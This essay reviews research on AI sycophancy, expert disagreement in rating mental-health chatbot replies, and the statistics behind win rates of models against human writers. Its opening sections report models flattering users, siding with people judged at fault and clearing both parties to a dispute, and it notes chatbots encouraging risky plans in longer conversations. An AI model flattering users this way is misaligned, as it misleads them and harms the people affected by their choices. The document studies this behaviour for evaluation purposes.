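Some harmful replies break no obvious rule. Sycophantic replies, for example, tell users what they want to hear, including by giving them approval they have not earned. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 AI models were sycophantic and how this affected people.

For one set of 3,027 questions seeking everyday advice, the human answers came from popular Reddit comments and professional advice columnists. Among answers that clearly approved or disapproved of what the user had done or planned, 39% of the human answers approved. The models' approval rate averaged about 87%, which is 48 percentage points higher. The lowest model's rate was 38 points above the human rate, according to a chart in The Decoder, a technology news site.

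The paper's abstract reports the overall result as "49% more often than humans", and an earlier version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gave 50%. Readers could easily mistake this for a relative increase, which would put the models' approval rate at only about 58%. The figures also exclude answers that took no clear side. For the everyday questions, the typical model's rate was based on only 885 answers.

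The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged that every one of these posters was, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, give the example of someone who found no bins in a park and left bags of trash on a tree branch. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable", while the top human comment explained that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their trash home. The poster might well prefer GPT-4o's answer to the human one, but the person who had to collect the bags probably wouldn't.

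Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to test whether such answers affect people. The 2025 version covered two of them, with 1,604 participants. In two experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be sycophantic or not.

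The sycophantic replies made people feel more "in the right", by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones. Willingness to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing, was 28%, 21% and 10% lower, respectively. In letters to the other person, half of the participants who had received sycophantic replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

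Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more, and were more willing to use it again. A preference vote would record their higher opinion of the reply but not the missing apology, so a model that did this kind of harm could gain votes over a human adviser who told people they were wrong.

Hiding the source of a reply doesn't remove the danger of sycophancy. In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants thought better of replies they believed a person had written, but sycophancy affected their judgment about equally under either label.

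Participants in the experiments did not choose between replies, because each saw only one kind. Someone who saw both might notice that the flattering one ignored the other person's side. But existing preference data suggests that raters lean toward flattery. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, examined 10,000 pairs from Anthropic's published helpfulness and harmlessness data. The preferred replies offered emotional validation slightly more often than the rejected ones (5% compared with 4%) and avoided direct guidance more often (47% compared with 41%). In advice conversations from three other collections, validation appeared in 38% of preferred replies and 33% of rejected ones. The differences are small, but training on many thousands of choices can turn a slight, consistent preference among raters into a habit in the model.

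The experiments also can't show how much of the effect came from flattery. One group received approval and the other criticism, so the flattery may have made people more stubborn, the criticism may have made them more apologetic, or both. A third group that received neutral replies would have helped separate these effects, but the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The ratings measured what people intended to do, not whether they made up with anyone.

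### Whose verdict counts?

A Reddit verdict is one community's opinion of right and wrong. A family in another country might disagree about who should pay for a wedding or care for a parent, and the answers of a model trained on text from around the world might differ too. When a model sides with the poster against the verdict, this could reflect different values or ordinary disagreement.

The choice of posts strengthens this objection. The researchers selected posts whose writers the community had condemned, so the human approval rate was 0% by design. Any independent judge, human or machine, would probably approve of some of the posters and look more sycophantic than Reddit. Cheng and colleagues say their result also held with crowdworkers' judgments, which supports their finding, but those judgments may reflect similar American norms.

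*ELEPHANT* includes a test that mostly avoids the problem. The test uses 1,591 posts in which the community sided with the poster, plus a GPT-4o rewrite of each story from the other person's point of view. A model with consistent values, whatever they are, should not clear both parties to the same dispute. On average, the 11 models told both parties they were not in the wrong in 48% of cases.

Rates varied widely between models around this average. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash each cleared both parties in 15% of disputes, GPT-5 in 22%, GPT-4o in 40% and a small Llama model from Meta in 68%. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a student project, found that DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason before it answers, also showed less of this behavior. All these models are now outdated, so the percentages are weak evidence about current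 assistants.

The test has weaknesses too. The models had to choose between "You're the Asshole" and "Not the Asshole", and could not say that nobody was at fault. A lenient model could clear both sides without being sycophantic. GPT-4o may also have made the wrongdoer more sympathetic when it rewrote the story. Still, the test is better evidence of sycophancy than the Reddit verdicts alone, because it compares each model's own verdicts on the two sides of the same story.

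*ELEPHANT* also compared the style of models' and people's replies to everyday advice questions. Models offered emotional validation in 72% of replies and people in 22%, while models avoided direct guidance in 84% and people in 21%. These gaps alone are not evidence of harm. For example, when a 32-year-old mother asked how to be more confident in making friends, a model began by assuring her that her feelings were normal, while a person just suggested a parent-and-baby group. The person's answer was more practical, but neither is clearly safer, since the reassurance probably did her no harm and she may have wanted it.

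### When clinicians disagree

Even expert raters may disagree about what is safe when the subject is dangerous. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies to invented messages about mental health. The replies came from four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. The psychiatrists had the same instructions and scored every reply on eight aspects of safety and quality.

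The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between replies rather than between raters. A correlation of 1 means complete agreement. For the psychiatrists, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers usually consider the minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where agreement matters most, and least about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

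Some of the disagreement arose because some psychiatrists consistently scored higher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. This would be fairly easy to handle in a comparison with human writers, because a strict rater who judges both the assistant's and the writers' responses marks both down.

Disagreement about what makes a reply good is harder to deal with. In interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities, such as putting safety first, keeping the person engaged, or paying attention to culture. Suppose someone hints at suicide. A writer asks what happened tonight, and a model gives a crisis line number and urges the person to call. A psychiatrist who puts safety first may prefer the model's reply, while one who wants to keep the person engaged may prefer the writer's. With only three raters, the result could depend on which psychiatrists the researchers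 hired.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found similarly limited agreement with more raters. The study collected 488 ratings of concerning chatbot behavior from 27 clinicians. The correlation between two clinicians' ratings of the same exchange was 0.41, and the intraclass correlation was 0.31. An AI judge's ratings correlated slightly better with an individual clinician's, at 0.49, but this doesn't show which clinician is right when clinicians disagree.

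The study also shows that comparing single replies can miss problems that emerge over a conversation. An AI model played users with vulnerabilities such as depression, mania or psychosis in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Concerning behavior increased as the conversations went on, often through replies that would be supportive in another context. For example, encouragement can be dangerous for someone in a manic episode who wants to act on a risky plan. The simulated user had instructions to provoke a failure and ended the conversation when it judged that it had succeeded, so part of the increase is due to the study's design. Even so, a rater who saw only one encouraging reply might have no reason to object to it.

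Newer chatbots generally behaved better than older ones from the same company, with xAI's Grok as the exception. Neither study included replies from human clinicians, so the results don't show whether a therapist would have scored better than the chatbots, or whether clinicians would agree more about a colleague's replies than about a chatbot's.

### Votes, violations and effects

Preference votes, violation rates and measured effects on people answer different questions about harm.

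| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vote | Which reply raters like more | Rare failures, pleasant but harmful advice, harm to other people |
| Violation rate | How often replies break written rules | Harm outside the rules, needless refusals, how serious each violation is |
| Effect on people | What people think, intend or do afterwards | Severe harms that researchers can't ethically risk, slow changes after the study ends |

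Preference votes are most useful for choosing between two acceptable replies, and are a poor way to decide whether either reply is acceptable. They can show, for example, whether people prefer a bare refusal or one that includes an explanation and offers other help.

Violation rates suit harms that people can describe in advance, such as instructions for making a weapon. For a fair comparison, the writers must answer the same provocative prompts as the model and know the same rules. Suppose each side answers 1,000 provocative prompts and 1,000 harmless ones that sound dangerous. The model breaks a rule 4 times and refuses 90 harmless requests, while the writers break a rule 12 times and refuse 15. By these counts, the model is safer but less helpful. Experts should also grade how serious each violation is, because the model's 4 could be worse than the writers' 12.

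Measuring how responses affect people gives the most direct evidence of harm, and it can detect harm from responses that participants enjoy. It is also slow and expensive, and researchers can't ethically give dangerous advice to people in crisis to measure the harm. Even when studying ordinary arguments, Cheng and colleagues asked participants to recall relatively low-stakes conflicts to limit distress.

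To compare the model with human advisers directly, researchers could randomly assign people with a real, minor conflict to talk to the model, a trained adviser or nobody, without revealing which of the first two they had. Participants would rate any advice they received and, a month later, report whether they had made up with the other person. Researchers should also ask the other person, whose account may differ.

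## From individual choices to a win rate

Researchers reduce hundreds or thousands of choices to a single percentage, and several decisions they make in doing so can change the result by a few points. Different decisions may erase a lead as small as 56% to 44%. The main examples here are Anthropic's 56% and 51%. The other figures are illustrative calculations unless a source is named.

### Elo scores and the order of subtraction

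An Elo rating turns a win rate into a lead in points. If R(A) and R(B) are the ratings of A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

The opponent's rating comes first in the subtraction, as it does in *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of speech models. In their main text, Bai and colleagues give a conversion formula that contains only a "difference" in Elo score, though an appendix shows the order of subtraction. Reversing the order would give a 42-point lead a win rate of 44% instead of 56%.

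There are two common ways to calculate the ratings. *MTalk-Bench* starts every model at 1,000 points and adjusts the ratings after each vote. A win over an equally rated model adds 2 points, and the final ratings depend slightly on the order of the votes. Anthropic instead looks for the ratings that make the full set of votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. With only two competitors, this method gives exactly the lead in the formula.

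Anthropic's results contradict each other on this scale. The two models' win rates against the writers imply that the HH model is 35 points above the helpful-only model and should beat it about 55% of the time. But crowdworkers preferred the helpful-only model in the direct helpfulness tests behind the paper's opening chart.

Suppose the helpful-only model leads the HH model by 30 Elo points in the direct tests. The HH model's 56% win rate against the writers puts them 42 points below it. The helpful-only model's 51% win rate puts them 7 points below that model, and so 23 points above the HH model. These two estimates of the writers' position differ by 65 points, a gap at which one source beats the other 59% of the time.

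### Why one scale may not fit

Elo gives each competitor one rating, whatever the prompt. No single rating can predict the results of a tennis player who wins on clay and loses on grass, and the same can be true of a model. The HH model might do better on the short, general questions the writers chose, while the helpful-only model does better on the tasks crowdworkers set in their own conversations. Each set of prompts could then fit an Elo scale well, but a chart that combined them would be inconsistent.

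Bai and colleagues presume that the prompts explain their mismatch, and another result in their paper makes this plausible. Their preference model predicted larger gains from training than crowdworkers' votes showed. They traced a significant part of this gap to differences between the prompts used for the predictions and the crowdworkers' conversations.

The researchers also warn that differences in preference scores may not add up. If A's replies score 2 points above B's on the preference model's scale, and B's score 2 points above C's, the formula predicts that people prefer A to C 98% of the time, but they would expect a lower percentage.

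Other explanations are possible. Crowdworkers may have ranked the replies to the writers' prompts by overall quality, whereas the chart's tests measured helpfulness. Chance could also explain some of the difference.

Anthropic already had data that could have narrowed down the cause of this conflict. Its crowdworkers ranked both models' replies together with the writer's, so the rankings include a direct comparison of the two models on the writers' prompts. If the HH model won about 55% of the time in that comparison, one scale would fit those prompts, and the conflict would come from a difference between the two tests. Bai and colleagues don't report that figure, and readers can't recover it from the other two, which are consistent with anything from 5% to 100%.

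The 5% case shows that the two published percentages barely constrain how often the HH model beats the helpful-only model. Suppose that in 51 of 100 rankings, the helpful-only model comes first, then the HH model, then the writer. In 44, the writer comes first, then the helpful-only model, then the HH model. In the other 5, the HH model comes first, then the writer, then the helpful-only model. The HH model then beats the writer 56 times and the helpful-only model beats the writer 51 times, but the HH model beats the helpful-only model only 5 times. Real rankings are unlikely to be this strange, but ruling them out requires the missing head-to-head figure.

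### How many votes a small lead needs

Even if raters have no preference between two sources, one will usually win a few more votes by chance. With n independent votes and a true win rate of 50%, the result falls within this distance of 50% about 95% of the time:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n) = 0.98 / √n

| Independent votes | Usual range if the true rate is 50% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 40.2% to 59.8% |
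| 267 | 44.0% to 56.0% |
| 1,000 | 46.9% to 53.1% |
| 9,604 | 49.0% to 51.0% |

At the usual 95% confidence level, a win rate of 56% excludes 50% only with about 267 votes or more, and a win rate of 51% needs about 9,600. The second lead over 50% is a sixth as large, so it requires 36 times as many votes.

Anthropic published no vote count for its comparison, so readers can't tell which row of the table applies. With a thousand independent votes, the HH model's lead would be reasonably secure, but the helpful-only model's lead could still easily be due to chance. The researchers describe the models and the writers as "roughly comparable", which is a safer reading of the 51% than a narrow win.

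A researcher planning a study needs more votes than the table suggests. If the true win rate is 56%, a study with 267 votes has only about an even chance of a result high enough to exclude 50%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the sample size needed to detect a difference of a given size with a given probability (the study's power). Adapted to a single win rate, the formula requires about 545 votes for an 80% chance of detecting a difference from 50% if the true win rate is 56%, and about 19,600 if it is 51%.

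The five-point gap between Anthropic's two models needs its own statistical test. Both models answered the same prompts and were compared with the same writers, so researchers should compare them ranking by ranking, as Miller recommends whenever two models are run on the same evaluation. A ranking helps separate the models' win rates only when it places the writer between the two models. If that happens a third of the time, about 510 independent rankings are enough to exclude a gap of zero. Treating the two percentages as if they came from separate experiments would require about 760.

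Many researchers still skip these calculations. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software tool for them, says that the literature has largely treated test results as exact measurements and reported them without error bars.

### Votes that are not independent

The formula above assumes that each vote adds new information, but votes by the same person resemble each other. Someone who likes chatty replies will keep choosing chatty replies. If each rater gives m votes, and ρ is the correlation between two votes by the same rater, the number of votes needed rises by a factor of

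1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 50 votes per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. A 56% result then requires about 920 votes instead of 267, and a 51% result requires about 33,000 instead of 9,600.

Even a correlation of 0.05 means that raters' personal win rates for the model have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. If the average is 56%, it would be ordinary for one rater to choose the model 45% of the time and another 67%.

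Collecting more votes from the same people helps less and less. Anthropic had about 30 select crowdworkers. If all of them ranked the writers' replies and gave 50 votes each, their 1,500 votes would be worth about 435 independent ones, for a margin of error of 4.7 points. However many votes they gave, the total could never be worth more than 600 independent ones (30 divided by the correlation of 0.05), which leaves a margin of 4 points. That is small enough to establish a lead with a 56% win rate, but not with 51%.

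This correction applies to claims about raters in general. A company that only wants to know what its own 30 reviewers prefer doesn't have to allow for other reviewers it might have hired.

Votes on the same prompt also resemble each other, because raters tend to reject the same bad replies. Anthropic found 63% agreement between its researchers and crowdworkers, which implies a correlation of about 0.25 between two votes on a pair. At that correlation, if three raters judge each of 100 pairs, their 300 votes carry about as much information as 200 independent votes. A thousand raters judging the same 100 pairs would provide the equivalent of fewer than 400, so the researcher would do better to add prompts.

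Miller measured how much grouping matters in real tests of Anthropic's models. Allowing for grouping made the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. The standard error was 1.88 times as large on a mathematics test with the same questions in several languages, and only 1.10 times as large on another reading test. The correction varies too much between tests to guess reliably without data from the study itself.

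The same logic applies to sampling the model more than once. In an example by Miller where questions vary widely in difficulty, taking two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and taking four cuts it by half. More answers can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from which questions the researchers happened to choose.

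In a comparison with human writers, votes are grouped by rater, by prompt and often by writer, since one careless writer may have answered 20 prompts. A practical way to handle these groupings together is the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random samples drawn from the data. Researchers should draw whole raters, prompts and writers at a time, since drawing single votes would ignore the grouping. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple tests but makes an exception for complicated sampling schemes, such as this one.

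### What the middle of 17 replies leaves out

Showing raters the middle one of 17 replies, as Anthropic did, sounds neutral, but it hides almost anything that happens only occasionally.

Suppose 10% of a model's replies are bad, independently of each other, and the preference model always ranks the bad ones last. Raters see a bad reply only if at least nine of the 17 are bad. The chance of that is

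P = Σ C(17, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(17 − k), for k from 9 to 17

where C(17, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies out of 17. The sum is about 0.0000115, or one prompt in 87,000.

| Bad replies the model writes | Bad replies raters see |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% |
| 20% | 0.26% |
| 30% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 96% |

Someone using the model normally gets one reply at a time, with no such filter. Conversations in Anthropic's data typically included about four choices between replies. In a conversation with four replies, a user of this model would have a 34% chance of getting at least one bad reply.

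Using the model's middle reply could account for Anthropic's whole lead, since the writers' answers had no comparable filter. If good replies beat the writer 56% of the time and bad ones always lose, a model with 10% bad replies would win 56% of the time with its middle reply but only 50.4% with a random one. This is only a possibility, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how often its 2022 models wrote bad replies.

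The filter works only if the preference model can detect bad replies. If it is no better than chance at detecting a particular mistake, such as a false date in the history of a word, raters see that mistake as often as the assistant makes it. Showing raters the middle reply therefore screens out obvious failures but not subtle ones.

Taking the middle reply can also understate the model's performance. If 10% of its replies are brilliant and the preference model ranks them first, raters will almost never see one. The middle reply is reasonable for choosing samples to print in a paper, but a random reply gives a better estimate of how the model compares with human writers.

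### Counting ties

The same votes can produce very different win rates, depending on how researchers treat ties. Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of responses, prefer the model's in 420 and the writer's in 330, and see no difference in 250.

| Rule for ties | Model | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 56% | 44% |
| Count each as half a win | 54.5% | 45.5% |
| Report "wins or ties" | 67% | 58% |
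| Count them as wins for neither | 42% | 33% |

The model leads under every rule, but a reader who doesn't know the rule could mistake 67% for a large win or 42% for a loss. Under "wins or ties", the measure behind GDPval's headline scores, the two sides' rates add up to 125%. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), a paper on AI research agents, uses the last rule in the table. The choice of rule hardly matters for its data because ties are rare. On one of its two sets of tasks, only 4 of 168 pairs tied, with scores rounded to three decimal places.

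When Anthropic compared models with each other, it discarded comparisons in which a crowdworker was unsure which reply was better. Bai and colleagues don't say whether they did the same when ranking the model against human writers. If they did, and half the comparisons were undecided, the 56% win rate would mean that the model won 28% of all comparisons and lost 22%. Counting each tie as half a win would give 53%.

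Dropping ties can also change which prompts the result describes. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examined votes from websites where people compare two anonymous models and 30–40% of comparisons end in a draw. Draws were about 1.4 times as likely on very easy questions and on highly objective ones. If the same holds for comparisons between models and human writers, dropping ties gives easy factual questions less weight, so the win rate mostly reflects harder questions and matters of taste. This could have mattered in 2022, since Anthropic's researchers thought many of the writers' prompts were easy.

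The paper also questions whether a draw means that two models are equally good. Ignoring draws when updating the models' ratings improved predictions of later results by 1–3%, which gives some support for leaving draws out when ranking many models. But a user choosing between a model and a writer should still know that a quarter of the comparisons were ties, so researchers should publish the counts of wins, ties and losses however they handle ties.

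Frequent ties can also be a problem for ratings like Elo. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) found that rankings from the Bradley–Terry model, the statistical model behind Anthropic's Elo formula, did poorly when a large share of comparisons were ties.

### Slight preferences and large ones

A vote records which reply a rater preferred but not by how much. The three models below each beat the writers on 56 of 100 prompts. The margins are differences in quality on a ten-point scale.

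| Model | Margin of each win | Margin of each loss | Average difference from the writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 point | 1 point | +0.12 |
| B | 5 points | 1 point | +2.36 |
| C | 1 point | 5 points | −1.64 |

Model A is practically interchangeable with the writers, B is much better, and C is worse despite winning most of the votes. C might write slightly smoother prose on most prompts but misunderstand the question on the rest. A publisher could use C's drafts if an editor caught these failures, but someone without an editor would be better off with the writers.

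*Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* found in real tests that average scores tended to penalize models that made rare but significant errors, while pairwise comparisons could still identify such models as strong. Which method is fairer depends on how much harm a mistake does. A win rate may be the better guide for a newsletter, where a dull sentence does little harm, but a leaflet that could give a wrong dose calls for the average or a separate count of serious errors.

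Researchers can ask raters how strong their preference is. Anthropic did this when collecting training data, but used the answers only to discard the weakest preferences and treated the rest equally. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a test in which GPT-4-Turbo is the judge and a "significant" win or loss counts as three. If all 56 of a model's wins are slight but 30 of its 44 losses are significant, this rule gives it 56 wins and 104 losses, and its win rate falls from 56% to 35%. The weight of three is arbitrary, and another judge might draw the line for "significant" elsewhere, so a researcher who weights votes should publish the unweighted result too.

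### What to report

Published guidance covers much of what a reader needs to check a win rate. Most of the questions in *STREAM (ChemBio)* about graders, sampling and human baselines apply to comparisons with people on any subject. For full credit, a report must give a measure of uncertainty for both the human and model results. Wei and colleagues (2025), cited in *STREAM*, found that small samples often make human baselines unreliable and recommend choosing the sample size with a power calculation.

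Other standards are less demanding on this point. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading AI tests, gives full marks for human performance if the developers report it and explain how they obtained it. Anthropic's 2022 comparison would probably pass, even though it doesn't report how many writers or votes it used. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers the planning stage, when researchers should set out their analysis in advance, run a pilot and check the quality of the judges.

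Developers don't always follow such guidance. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports on leading models from spring 2025 against *STREAM*. All three included some of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from all three.

The following list adapts this guidance to preference votes. It adds the tie rule, the allowance for grouped votes and the size of preferences because they matter for votes in particular.

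1. How many writers, prompts, raters and votes did the study include, and how many votes came from each rater and on each prompt?
2. How did the researchers choose the sample size, and did they choose it before collecting any votes?
3. How many replies did the model write to each prompt, and by what rule did the researchers choose the one raters saw? Did the writers' replies go through any similar selection?
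4. How did the writers' task differ from the model's?
5. Did raters know who wrote each reply, how often did they agree, and how did the researchers settle disagreements?
6. How many wins, ties and losses were there, and how did ties count?
7. What is the 95% range for the win rate after allowing for repeated votes by the same rater and on the same prompt?
8. How strong were the preferences, and how did the result differ between kinds of prompt?
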